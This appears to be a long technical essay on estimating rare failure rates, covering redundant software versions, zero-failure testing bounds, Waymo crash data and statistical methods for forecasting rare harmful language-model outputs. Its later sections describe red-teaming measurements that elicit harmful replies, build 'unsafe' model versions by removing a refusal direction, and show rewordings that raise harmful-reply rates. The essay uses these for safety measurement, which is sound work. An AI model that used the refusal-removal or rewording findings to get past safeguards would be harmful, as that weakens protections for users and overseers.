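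Even in the puzzle, voting would have failed on any step that the model usually got wrong. If 60% of its replies on a step were wrong, the wrong move would win the vote with a probability of 77%. Some steps needed many more votes than others, which suggested that errors on those steps were correlated. The system therefore also used "red-flagging", which discards suspicious replies before the vote. Its success depended on dividing the task into a million steps, none of them hard. Handling a customer's complaint or a busy junction cannot easily be divided in that way.

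### From ordinary errors to rare ones

All of these experiments measure failures common enough to count. The students' programs failed on about seven inputs in 10,000, and Chen's 17 events came from 330 questions. At these rates, redundancy usually helps compared with using one version picked at random, often reducing failures by a factor of 3 to 20. It helps much less if the buyer already knows which version is best.

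The same factors need not apply to rare failures. Suppose one input in ten million defeats every program that anyone would write. A million random tests have only about a 10% chance of including such an input. If one appeared, it would add a single failure to the hundreds that an average program already has. But after a vote has removed most of the ordinary failures, such inputs could cause much of the remaining failure, and adding more versions would not prevent it.

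There are reasons to expect that rarer failures are more often shared. Testing removes the faults that are easy to find, and those that survive may be misunderstandings that several people have in common. In a German experiment that Bishop describes, faults in the specification made up 12 of the 104 faults found in three versions of a reactor program, but 10 of the 18 left after acceptance testing. Knight and Leveson suggested the same explanation for the many shared faults in their programs. The higher correlation on edge cases in contest problems also suggests that rarer failures are more often shared, but an edge case that a tester thought of may not be rare in use, and some rare failures are not edge cases.

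The 1986 data contain a few rarer failures, but these don't establish what fraction of such failures are shared. One Virginia program failed only twice in a million tests and shared both failures with a program from California. Another Virginia program failed 53 times and shared almost none of its failures. There is no measurement of the shared fraction for failures that happen once in ten million uses, so a designer should allow for anything up to 100%.

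All the experiments also need a reference program, a set of tests or an answer key to recognise a failure. If the reference makes the same mistake as the programs, the experiment does not count it as a failure. Knight and Leveson thought this very unlikely for their reference program, which had already run on several million inputs. Shared mistakes are a greater concern for language models in open-ended work, where there is often no reference and the evaluator may be another model with the same weaknesses.

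Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, concluded that diverse versions clearly bring some improvement, but that there was no agreement on how much. They thought it even harder to establish how reliable a particular system is. Experiments with language models have added many more cases but have not changed these conclusions. A company can reasonably add a second, different model to catch ordinary errors, but it cannot multiply the two models' failure rates to claim that a rare failure has become negligible.

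## What testing without a failure can show

A company that cannot establish a tiny failure rate by multiplying probabilities can still run the whole system many times and count the failures. When failures are rare, the count will often be zero. A count of zero puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but the strength of that limit depends on how many runs there were, how similar they were, and whether the system or its users have changed since.

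### The limit of three over n

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each use, and the uses are independent draws from the operational profile. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ exp(−*np*).

The chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests falls to 5% when *np* = −ln(0.05), which is 2.996, or when the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*. At any higher failure rate, the chance of a clean record is below 5%. Statisticians therefore call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

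| Uses without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures in the next billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 3 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound. One failure in *n* uses raises the bound to 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to 6.3/*n*. To lower the bound without more uses, a tester needs extra information, such as a prior belief or, for language models, the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs.

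To support a claim that a system fails at most once in ten million uses, testers need 30 million uses without a failure. A system that only just meets the claim would fail three times on average during such a test, so it has a 5% chance of passing. A system with a failure rate ten times lower has a 74% chance. Builders who want to demonstrate a failure rate by testing therefore need a system that fails much less often than that rate.

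A clean record is also weak evidence that an equally long run of future uses will be clean. After *n* clean uses, an analyst who initially treated every failure rate as equally likely would calculate the chance that the next *m* are clean as (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1). By this formula, after a million clean uses, the chance that the next million are clean is only about one half.

### A million years of testing

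Butler and Finelli applied this kind of arithmetic to a life-critical system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, or once in ten billion hours. The average wait for the first failure is about 1.14 million years with one unit on test, 114,000 years with ten units, and 114 years with 10,000. A test without a failure would have to run three times as long to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this. They also calculated a failure rate of 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for three independent versions that vote, and even that rate would take one unit about 32,000 years to confirm.

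They noted that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. Copies of a language model are much cheaper to run, and a chatbot with a billion daily users could reach three billion uses in three days. But somebody would have to judge all three billion answers to know that none was a failure, and users would bear the risk during the test.

### Starting from a partial belief

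The 3/*n* bound leaves out everything that builders know before the test, such as how thoroughly they checked a backup system. Bayesian inference can use that knowledge, but few people can justify every detail of a prior. When a test produces no failures, the details they make up can largely determine the answer.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only part of a prior and assumes the worst about the rest. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to driverless cars. It calculates how many miles without a death would show that a car is at least as safe as US drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The calculation has four steps.

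1. The assessor states a partial belief. Here it is 90% confidence, from design checks and simulation, that the car meets an engineering goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers.
2. The method finds the least favourable prior that fits this belief. It puts the whole 90% exactly at the goal, the worst rate that the belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to catch by testing.
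3. The assessor updates this prior. If *b* is the human rate and ε is the goal, then after *n* miles without a death the odds that the car is safe enough are 9 × exp((*b* − ε)*n*) to 1.
4. The assessor solves for *n*. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so *n* = ln(19/9) ÷ (*b* − ε), or 69 million miles.

The 3/*n* rule would require 275 million miles. The conservative method needs fewer because the assessor starts with 90% confidence in the goal and the test only has to raise that to 95%. A car just as dangerous as the average human driver would have a 47% chance of covering the 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor had started with 10% confidence, the conservative method would require 476 million miles. It needs fewer miles than the 3/*n* rule only when the initial confidence is above about 50%.

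The initial belief therefore needs evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety backup, without machine learning, that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Whatever the initial confidence, no number of miles without a failure can support a claim that the car is better than the engineering goal.

Under the same formula, one death during the test raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The partial belief allows for a car so safe that a death would be almost impossible, so in the worst case a single death is strong evidence that the car is not that safe.

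### Tests that resemble each other

All these calculations assume independent tests. Near-copies, such as successive images of the same taxiway sign, add little evidence. If a million test requests form 1,000 batches that each pass or fail as a whole, the upper bound on the failure rate is three in 1,000 instead of three in a million.

Even a slight suspicion that tests are correlated can greatly raise the bound on the failure rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an assessor who has seen 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% bound on the failure rate is 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor gives a 0.35% probability to the tests being positively correlated, the bound rises to one in ten.

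In the worst case behind this result, the first test determines the results of all the others. A bad system with a 10% chance of failing that first test therefore has a 90% chance of a clean run of any length. But a good system that fails independently once in 100,000 uses has a 37% chance of surviving 100,000 tests and a 0.005% chance of surviving a million. A longer clean run therefore increasingly favors the bad system as the explanation, and the assessor's guaranteed confidence eventually falls.

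A record without failures can be a reason for suspicion, because the test inputs may all have been easy or the program that checks the answers may be missing failures. Salako and Zhao show that a few isolated failures can help confidence in the long run, because they rule out the possibility that every test had to have the same result. Confidence also stops falling if the assessor can give some probability to the software being perfect. That may be reasonable for a simple shutdown system in a nuclear plant, but not for a learned system. The bound of one in ten is a worst case, not an estimate of the failure rate. A tester can guard against that worst case by varying the conditions and by planting known failures to see whether the checker finds them.

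### Field data with details missing

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) applies the conservative method to records from use. Its example is a driverless car's monitor, which either allows a planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly.

Deciding whether the monitor failed is difficult. Engineers can look at what happened after the monitor allowed a movement, but if it braked, they have to simulate what would have happened otherwise, and the simulation may be wrong. Salako and Muhammad assume that the engineers judge this correctly and study a simpler flaw, a log that records each failure but not its kind.

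The missing detail makes no difference until a failure occurs, but after one failure it can make a huge difference. Suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then a mistake. An assessor who ignores the kind of mistake needs roughly ten billion more correct decisions to restore the earlier confidence, while one who takes it into account needs about ten trillion. In the worst case, a good monitor hardly ever makes that kind of mistake, so seeing one is strong evidence that the monitor is not good. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor *never* makes it, no number of later correct decisions can restore the earlier confidence.

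An assessor who uses a cautious method on incomplete data can therefore reach an optimistic conclusion. To prevent this, Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every combination of failure kinds that fits the log and reporting the lowest confidence. Their numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real car, but recording the kind of each failure is still worthwhile.

### What the driverless miles show

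The figure of 275 million miles comes from a 2016 calculation by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. That distance seemed far off then, but Waymo, a robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, has now reported 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. At the 2013 US fatality rate, human driving over that distance would have caused about three deaths.

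RAND's figure applies only if there are no deaths, but there were fatal crashes during these miles. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, none of them apparently Waymo's fault. Two, in San Francisco and Arizona, fall within the 271.3 million miles. If both are counted, the 95% upper bound is 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about twice the human death rate. Excluding them lowers the bound to 1.1, almost exactly the human rate, but that comparison would be unfair because the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault. Waymo also says it has not driven enough miles to judge fatal crashes separately.

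The evidence on less severe crashes is much stronger.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Involving a Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Death | about 3 | at least 2 |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 |

The first row uses the national rate. The others use Waymo's own benchmarks, which it adjusts to the parts of each city where its cars drive. A fall from 58 serious crashes to three makes it likely that deaths are rarer too, but only if fatal crashes have similar causes to crashes that cause serious injuries.

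*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found similar results. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 64 crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

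Counts of minor crashes can mislead because companies report bumps that most drivers would not. IIHS judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes, from all the companies, were serious enough for a typical driver to report. In 41% of Waymo's collisions, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour. Raw counts also rise with the size of the fleet. The Los Angeles Times counted 69 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, but without the mileage, it is impossible to tell whether the cars became more dangerous. Other robotaxi companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates.

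### Removing faults as they appear

Engineers seldom leave a fault in place after a test reveals it. Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield derived a limit for this situation that does not require knowing how large the faults are. Let a fault cause failures at a rate λ per use, and suppose engineers remove it the first time it does so. The chance that it survives *t* uses is exp(−λ*t*), so its average contribution to the failure rate after *t* uses is

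λ × exp(−λ*t*).

This is largest when λ = 1/*t*, where it equals 1/(*et*), with *e* ≈ 2.718. A more frequent fault has probably gone already, and a rarer one adds little. With *N* faults at the start, the average failure rate after *t* uses is therefore at most

*N* ÷ (*et*).

With ten faults and a million uses, the limit is about 3.7 failures per million uses. To lower it to one failure per ten million uses, the system would need about 37 million uses.

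The limit holds only if the operational profile stays the same and people notice every failure, find the fault behind it and remove it without adding another. Someone must also know the number of faults, or at least a maximum. The limit applies to the average over all the ways that testing might have gone, so a particular program can be worse.

The limit rises in inverse proportion to the share of failures that staff notice. If they notice only one in ten, each fault survives longer and the limit rises tenfold, to 37 per million. This is a serious problem for learned systems, which often fail silently. Repairs that work only half the time also double the limit.

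The number of faults is an even bigger problem. Engineers can roughly estimate it for an ordinary program from earlier projects, but nobody knows how many separate regions of failing inputs a language model has. If there were 100,000, the limit after a million uses would be 3.7%, which is too high to be useful.

Data from real repairs show how slow the later progress can be. Butler and Finelli reproduce results for a program that failed on 98% of inputs at first and on 0.08% after five repairs. Extrapolating the trend, they estimate that the program would need about 17 repairs to reach one failure per billion hours, even if it handled just one input a minute. Finding the last of those faults would take 22 billion tests, or 42 years of testing at a thousand times normal speed.

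### Failures of a kind not yet seen

A tester may also want to know how likely it is that the next failure will be something new. The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate of this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If a tester has recorded *F* failures, and *s* kinds of failure have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about

*s* ÷ *F*.

Suppose reviewers found 50 failures in a million uses of a booking agent. Three common kinds accounted for 38 of them, two kinds occurred three times each, one occurred twice and four occurred once each. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is then about 4/50, or 8%. This estimate comes from removing each failure in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the other 49, which is not the case for four of the 50.

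Multiplying the 8% by the overall failure rate of 50 per million uses gives a rate of four failures of unseen kinds per million uses. This equals the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of uses. Four is a small count, so the true figure could easily be twice as high. If no kind had appeared exactly once, the estimate would be zero, but the list could still be incomplete.

Software testers can use the Good-Turing estimate even before anything has failed. In fuzzing, a tool runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. Marcel Böhme proposed treating each path that an input takes through the program like a species that a biologist might discover. If a million inputs include five paths seen only once, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about five in a million. A failure on an undiscovered path cannot be more likely than that. However, the estimate applies only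 to inputs that the tool generates, which may be very unlike the inputs that people send.

For language models, the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind also depends on how the tester sorts failures. A tester who describes each false statement in detail may count 50 kinds in 50 failures, and would then estimate that the next failure is certain to be of a new kind. Filing them all under "wrong fact" would leave few kinds that appear only once, and so give a lower estimate. Testers should choose the categories before counting. The count also leaves out failures that reviewers don't recognise.

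### After an update or a change in use

Waymo's crash figures pool many versions of its software, because dividing the miles between versions would leave too few for each. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect, but it provides less evidence about the version now on the road.

Strictly speaking, the *n* in the 3/*n* bound resets to zero after every update, because a retrained model may fail on inputs that the old one handled. Zhao and colleagues show how an assessor can carry over some of the evidence. Suppose the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. With 99% confidence it needs about 19 million more, and with 80% confidence about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original requirement because the assessor has replaced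 a 90% belief that the car meets its engineering goal with a vague belief that the new version is probably no worse.

An update can also undo the progress from removing faults. The program with ten faults had a limit of 3.7 failures per million after a million uses. If an update adds a single fault, that fault alone could contribute up to 37 failures per million after 10,000 more uses. The Good-Turing count also applies only to the version tested, so testers need a new list of failures for the new version.

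A shift in the operational profile is easier to handle if it only changes how common familiar inputs are. If no input becomes more than five times as common, the failure rate and its upper bound can rise at most fivefold. The system might fail on every entirely new input, as in the stop-sign example, so if such inputs make up 0.1% of later use, a bound of three failures per million becomes about 1,003 per million.

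Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers city streets but not freeways. Its excellent record on city streets was little help in predicting the string of incidents that led California to ban its driverless taxis from freeways in November 2026. CBS News reported the ban, and the company's suspension of freeway trips everywhere, in *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*. In one of the incidents, three of the cars drove into a construction zone, according to *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега (2026).

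### What staged release can gain

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a few users first and expands only if nothing goes wrong. Each stage tests the version on real inputs while limiting how many users a failure could affect.

Suppose the stages allow 20,000 uses, then 200,000, 2 million and 20 million. A fault that causes a failure once in 10,000 uses has an 86% chance of appearing in the first stage, and would cause two failures there on average. If the company had instead released the version at once to ten million uses a day and found the fault after a day, the fault would have caused about 1,000 failures. A fault that causes a failure once in ten million uses has an 80% chance of getting through the first three stages unseen. It would probably appear in the fourth, again after a couple of failures. Staging therefore reduces the harm from common faults, but it does not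 find rare ones any sooner.

The 3/*n* bound can help set the length of each stage. After *n* clean uses, the next *m* uses should produce at most 3*m*/*n* failures on average, if the true rate is no higher than the bound. A stage ten times as long as all earlier use could therefore produce up to 30 failures on average, compared with up to three for a stage as long as all earlier use. A company that fears severe failures should choose shorter stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar approach to driverless cars, called "confidence bootstrapping", in which safe operation at each stage supports a cautious prediction for the next. If even one failure would be catastrophic, the company needs other safeguards before the first stage.

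The early users also have to resemble the later ones, because employees and enthusiasts may never send the requests that trigger a fault. And the company has to keep each version unchanged long enough to observe many uses of it. A booking agent that handles 10,000 requests a day and gets a new model every month will have at most 300,000 uses per version, so a month without a failure can only show that it fails less than about once in 100,000 uses. To support a lower figure, the company would have to update the agent less often or find good evidence that each new version is no worse than the last.

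## Estimating the frequency of rare language-model behaviours

Counting failures is a slow way to estimate their frequency when they are rare, but a language model's token probabilities can be used instead. A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. A tester who can see these probabilities can work out how likely a model is to give a particular bad reply, even if it has never given it.

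### A probability for every query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's reply shows a specified behaviour. This is the *f*(*x*) in the formula for the failure rate. A single sampled reply to a query will usually show no failure, whether this probability is one in a hundred or one in a billion.

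In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful behaviour a test can miss when it uses only one reply per request. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any jailbreaking tricks. They first took a single reply to each request, built from the most probable token at every step. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Qwen2.5-7B, the single-reply rate was also 1.6%, but the rate with 10,000 replies was only 64%.

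Some of these failures may be harmless replies that the judge, which was itself a language model, flagged by mistake. A judge that wrongly flags an average of one harmless reply in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 harmless replies.

### Forecasting the worst query

For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics, Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, had a model write 100,000 queries meant to draw out harmful information. For several Claude models, they measured each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model gives one specific harmful answer to that query. They wanted to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from a test of 100 to 1,000.

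These probabilities span many orders of magnitude, so the method converts each probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*),

using natural logarithms. The score is −2.63 for one in a million, −1.53 for one in a hundred and 0.37 for one half. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

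log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. Among *n* queries, the worst should score about as high as the level that one query in *n* exceeds. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives

ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) ÷ *a*,

and *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns the score back into a probability.

To illustrate the line with two points instead of ten, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁶. The exponent's magnitude falls from 8 to 6 over this tenfold increase in queries, so on the straight line each further tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.75.

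| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 1 in 340 |
| 10 million (forecast) | 1 in 79 |

The forecast is sensitive to the few queries with the highest probabilities. If the highest of the 1,000 probabilities were one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about one in 90, or 26 times as high.

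In the experiments, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average factor of more than 1,000. A company that relies on a single forecast should therefore plan for the forecast possibly being useless.

The baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and extrapolates from it. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the worst query in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight line. This is probably the more important difference for a safety decision, because a company relying on an underestimate might release a model that it should have held back.

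The probability of one exact answer doesn't count replies that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated the information was there. They focused on cases where no test query produced the keyword more than half the time but some later query did. The forecast predicted that such a query would appear in 75% of those cases.

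### Sampling from a model that misbehaves more often

Sampling whole replies is expensive when failures are rare. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing replies from a different model that fails more often, then reweighting them. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability of reply *y* under the model being tested and *q*(*y*) its probability under the unsafe version. Let *h*(*y*) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not. With *k* replies drawn from the unsafe version, the estimated failure probability is

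(1/*k*) × Σ [*p*(*y*) ÷ *q*(*y*)] × *h*(*y*).

Suppose a query has only two possible harmful replies.

| | Probability in the tested model | Probability in the unsafe version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.00008 | 0.20 | 0.0004 |
| Reply B | 0.00002 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |

The true failure probability is one in 10,000, so 500 replies from the tested model would have only a 5% chance of including a failure. On average, 500 replies from the unsafe version would include 100 of A and 50 of B. With those counts, the estimate is (100 × 0.0004 + 50 × 0.0002) ÷ 500, which equals the true probability. The estimate's typical error is about 7%. Sampling the tested model directly would take almost two million replies to reach the same precision.

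Gains are much smaller with real replies, because a long reply can go wrong in many ways and the weights vary more. Angell and colleagues made their unsafe versions by finding the direction in a model's internal activity that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, and partly removing it so that the model refused less often. Using these versions, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with direct sampling, and could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

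The evidence is weakest at the lowest failure rates. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, that many samples would contain one failure on average, and none 37% of the time. They also left out requests for which the direct samples contained no failure. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a model through an interface cannot use it.

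### Failures that the unsafe version rarely produces

Importance sampling can give badly wrong estimates if the unsafe version produces some failures much less often than the tested model does. If the example also included a harmful reply C, with a probability of 0.0001 in the tested model but only 0.00001 in the unsafe version, the true failure probability would be one in 5,000. There is a 99.5% chance that C would not appear in 500 samples from the unsafe version, and the estimate would then stay near one in 10,000, half the true value. If C did appear once, its weight of 10 would raise the estimate to about 2%, 100 times the true value.

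*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual warning signs fail here. Testers check whether a few samples carry most of the weight, but a harmful reply that has not yet appeared has no weight to inspect, so the weights look excellent until it does. The ideal unsafe version of the model would make every harmful reply more likely by the same factor.

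Yang and colleagues try to get closer to this ideal by adjusting the model's weights, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They tested the method on events as rare as one in a billion. To check the estimates, they chose events whose probability they could calculate another way, mostly the appearance of a particular token in the reply. For GPT-2 Small events rarer than one in ten million, 128 samples were typically enough to keep 95% of estimates within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. This is impressive for such rare events, but it is much easier to steer a model towards a chosen token than towards, say, an agent's decision to delete a database.

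### Measuring what fine-tuning has suppressed

Developers often reduce a failure by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected examples. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the change made by fine-tuning to measure what remains of the failure. They compare the two models' probabilities for each token and run the change in reverse:

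log *p*ₖ = log *p*(original) + *k* × [log *p*(original) − log *p*(fine-tuned)] + a constant.

Setting *k* = −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and *k* = 0 gives the original. Larger values exaggerate whatever fine-tuning removed. For example, if fine-tuning cut the odds of a bad token from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, each increase of 1 in *k* multiplies the odds by ten, so at *k* = 2 they are one in ten.

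In their main example, a model completes a line of code that compares two secret values. It fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, because the running time can leak information about the secret. At *k* = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 completions failed. The slope can be calculated from the token probabilities of those failures, so a single batch gives both the failure rate at that *k* and how fast it changes with *k*. Reichherzer and colleagues then extrapolate back to the fine-tuned model, assuming that the logarithm of the failure rate keeps falling linearly.

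A small error in the slope matters over such a distance. If the failure rate falls by a factor of five each time *k* drops by one, the 12% at *k* = 4.5 becomes about one in 58,000 at *k* = −1. If the true factor is four, the rate is about one in 17,000.

Even so, 37 of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, including some for failure rates below one in 10,000. Reweighting the same samples worked about as well when failures took a single form. It did worse on some longer programs, where the exaggerated model seldom wrote the failures typical of the fine-tuned one. In one case the reweighted estimate was too low by a factor of 77, while the slope estimate was 31% too high. In another case the slope estimate was too low by a factor of eight. All the tests used one model, Qwen3-8B, and short pieces of code.

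### Testing a model through its public interface

A company that sees only a model's replies can still do better than direct sampling if the failure comes in degrees. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) studied replies that run on far too long or repeat themselves. They generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 10% with the worst replies, and varied those to make new prompts whose replies were at least as bad. They repeated this until enough replies passed the limit that defines a failure.

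With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, a tenth of the first replies exceeded 878 tokens. The next two rounds raised the threshold to 1,719 and then 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the final set exceeded the limit of 20,000. Multiplying the shares gives

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335,

or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 calls, and the same number of direct samples would have produced about one such reply. The method depends on having intermediate levels to climb. A reply of 8,000 tokens is partway to 20,000, but there may be nothing partway to an unauthorized refund.

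The estimated frequency also depends heavily on the source of the prompts. Eshra and colleagues turn random points in a small model's representation of language into 40-token prompts. Switching to a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. One Nemotron model ran past the limit on 54.5% of prompts from one source and 0.93% from another. Phi-4-reasoning did so on all 200 prompts it received, which is clearly not its failure rate in ordinary use. Eshra and colleagues call their results controlled reference measures, not estimates of how common a behaviour is in deployment. A company can use them to compare models on the same prompts, but multiplying them by its number of customers would not give a reliable estimate of failures in use.

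### When an underestimate costs more

Two estimators can be equally far from the truth and still differ in value to a company, because overestimating a danger may waste some money while underestimating it may cause an accident. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a way of scoring estimates that takes this into account. If the true probability is *q* and the estimate is *r*, the penalty is the integral of

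|*t* − *q*| ÷ (*t* + ε)^α

over all values of *t* between *q* and *r*. A larger α makes underestimates more expensive. The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, a common result when a search finds no failures. The table ignores ε and rescales the penalties so that they do not depend on how rare the event is.

| Estimate | Penalty at α = 1.5 | Penalty at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
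| Ten times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Ten times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |

Which method performed best depended on how the two kinds of error were weighted. Parulekar and Liu compared their own estimator with an older one that tends to overestimate. Theirs did better or about equally well when both kinds of error were penalised equally, but the older one did better when underestimates were penalised more. They used tiny models with one to four layers, for which they had reference probabilities from about four billion runs, so the ranking may not hold for larger models. Even so, a company should decide how serious each kind of error would be before it chooses an estimator.

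### What the estimates take for granted

All these methods estimate the probability of a behaviour that testers have already named. They cannot reveal failures that nobody has named, so testers still need to count the kinds of failure seen only once.

The judge must also identify the behaviour correctly. A judge that misses a fifth of failures lowers the estimate by only a fifth, but false alarms are much worse when failures are rare. If the true rate is one in 10,000 and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, the measured rate is about 11 times the true rate, and taking more samples does not correct this. Reichherzer and colleagues largely avoid this problem by checking outputs with a parser or by running the code, but no such check exists for most conversations.

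These estimates are reliable only if future queries resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues drew both from the same source and did not study what happens when users or attackers change their behaviour. Even rewording a request can greatly change the risk. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without changing its meaning. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. They could predict the worst risk among unseen rewordings quite accurately, but they had split the rewordings at random, so nearly every unseen one was similar to some of the tested ones. Predicting the risk from new kinds of request would be harder.

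Finally, the forecast depends on the tail continuing in the fitted shape. Suppose that one query in ten million contains an odd phrase that triggers the behaviour every time. A test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss it, and the ten highest scores then won't reflect it. In the worked example, the line would predict a worst-case probability of one in 79 among ten million queries, when the true value could easily be one. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Nobody has verified a millionfold extrapolation, such as from 1,000 queries to a billion.

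### Decisions that an estimate can inform

An estimate with a known margin of error can supply the range of failure rates needed to compare safeguards. In the earlier comparison of four safeguards, faster repair was the best whenever the fault caused fewer than 100 failures per million uses. If the estimate is 30 per million and is accurate to within a factor of three, the range is 10 to 90, so faster repair is the best choice. If it is accurate only to within a factor of ten, the range is 3 to 300, and another safeguard might be better. Based on the accuracy reported so far, the slope method might be accurate enough to make such a choice for a fine-tuned model, but a worst-query forecast usually would not be.

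Comparisons are safer than absolute figures, because errors in the judge or the choice of queries may affect both sides similarly. A developer can use them to check whether a repair made a failure rarer, or to decide which failure to fix first. Jones and colleagues also used forecasts to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for finding dangerous queries. This method picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often better. When the two differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast-based choice was correct 79% of the time.

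Elicitation probabilities could also show whether a duplicate model would help. Suppose two models each fail once in 100,000 uses. If both have a one in 1,000 chance of failing on the same hard 1% of queries, and their outputs vary independently, they fail together once in 100 million uses and share only 0.1% of their failures. If both always fail on the same one query in 100,000, they share all their failures. Estimating both models' failure probabilities on the same queries can distinguish these cases, which is hard to do by counting failures. Angell and colleagues have such estimates for five models on the same harmful requests, but did not use them for this purpose.

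To set limits on exposure, Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during a release. The highest elicitation probability so far shows how close the model has come to the behaviour, and the line gives an estimate of how many more queries it can answer before the risk becomes too high. Updating also bases the forecast on real queries instead of test queries, which makes it less vulnerable to a change in use.

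An estimate can also determine what share of failures a monitor must catch. If a company expects one failure per million uses over a billion uses, and can tolerate ten, its monitor has to catch 99% of the 1,000 failures. If the estimate is ten times too low, the monitor has to catch 99.9%.

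## Experiments on monitors that watch a system in use

A monitor could catch every failure by raising an alarm on every use. Its coverage therefore means little without its false-alarm rate, the share of correct uses on which it raises an alarm. Both figures depend on what the monitor checks. Many measurements come from image recognition, where researchers can count thousands of errors.

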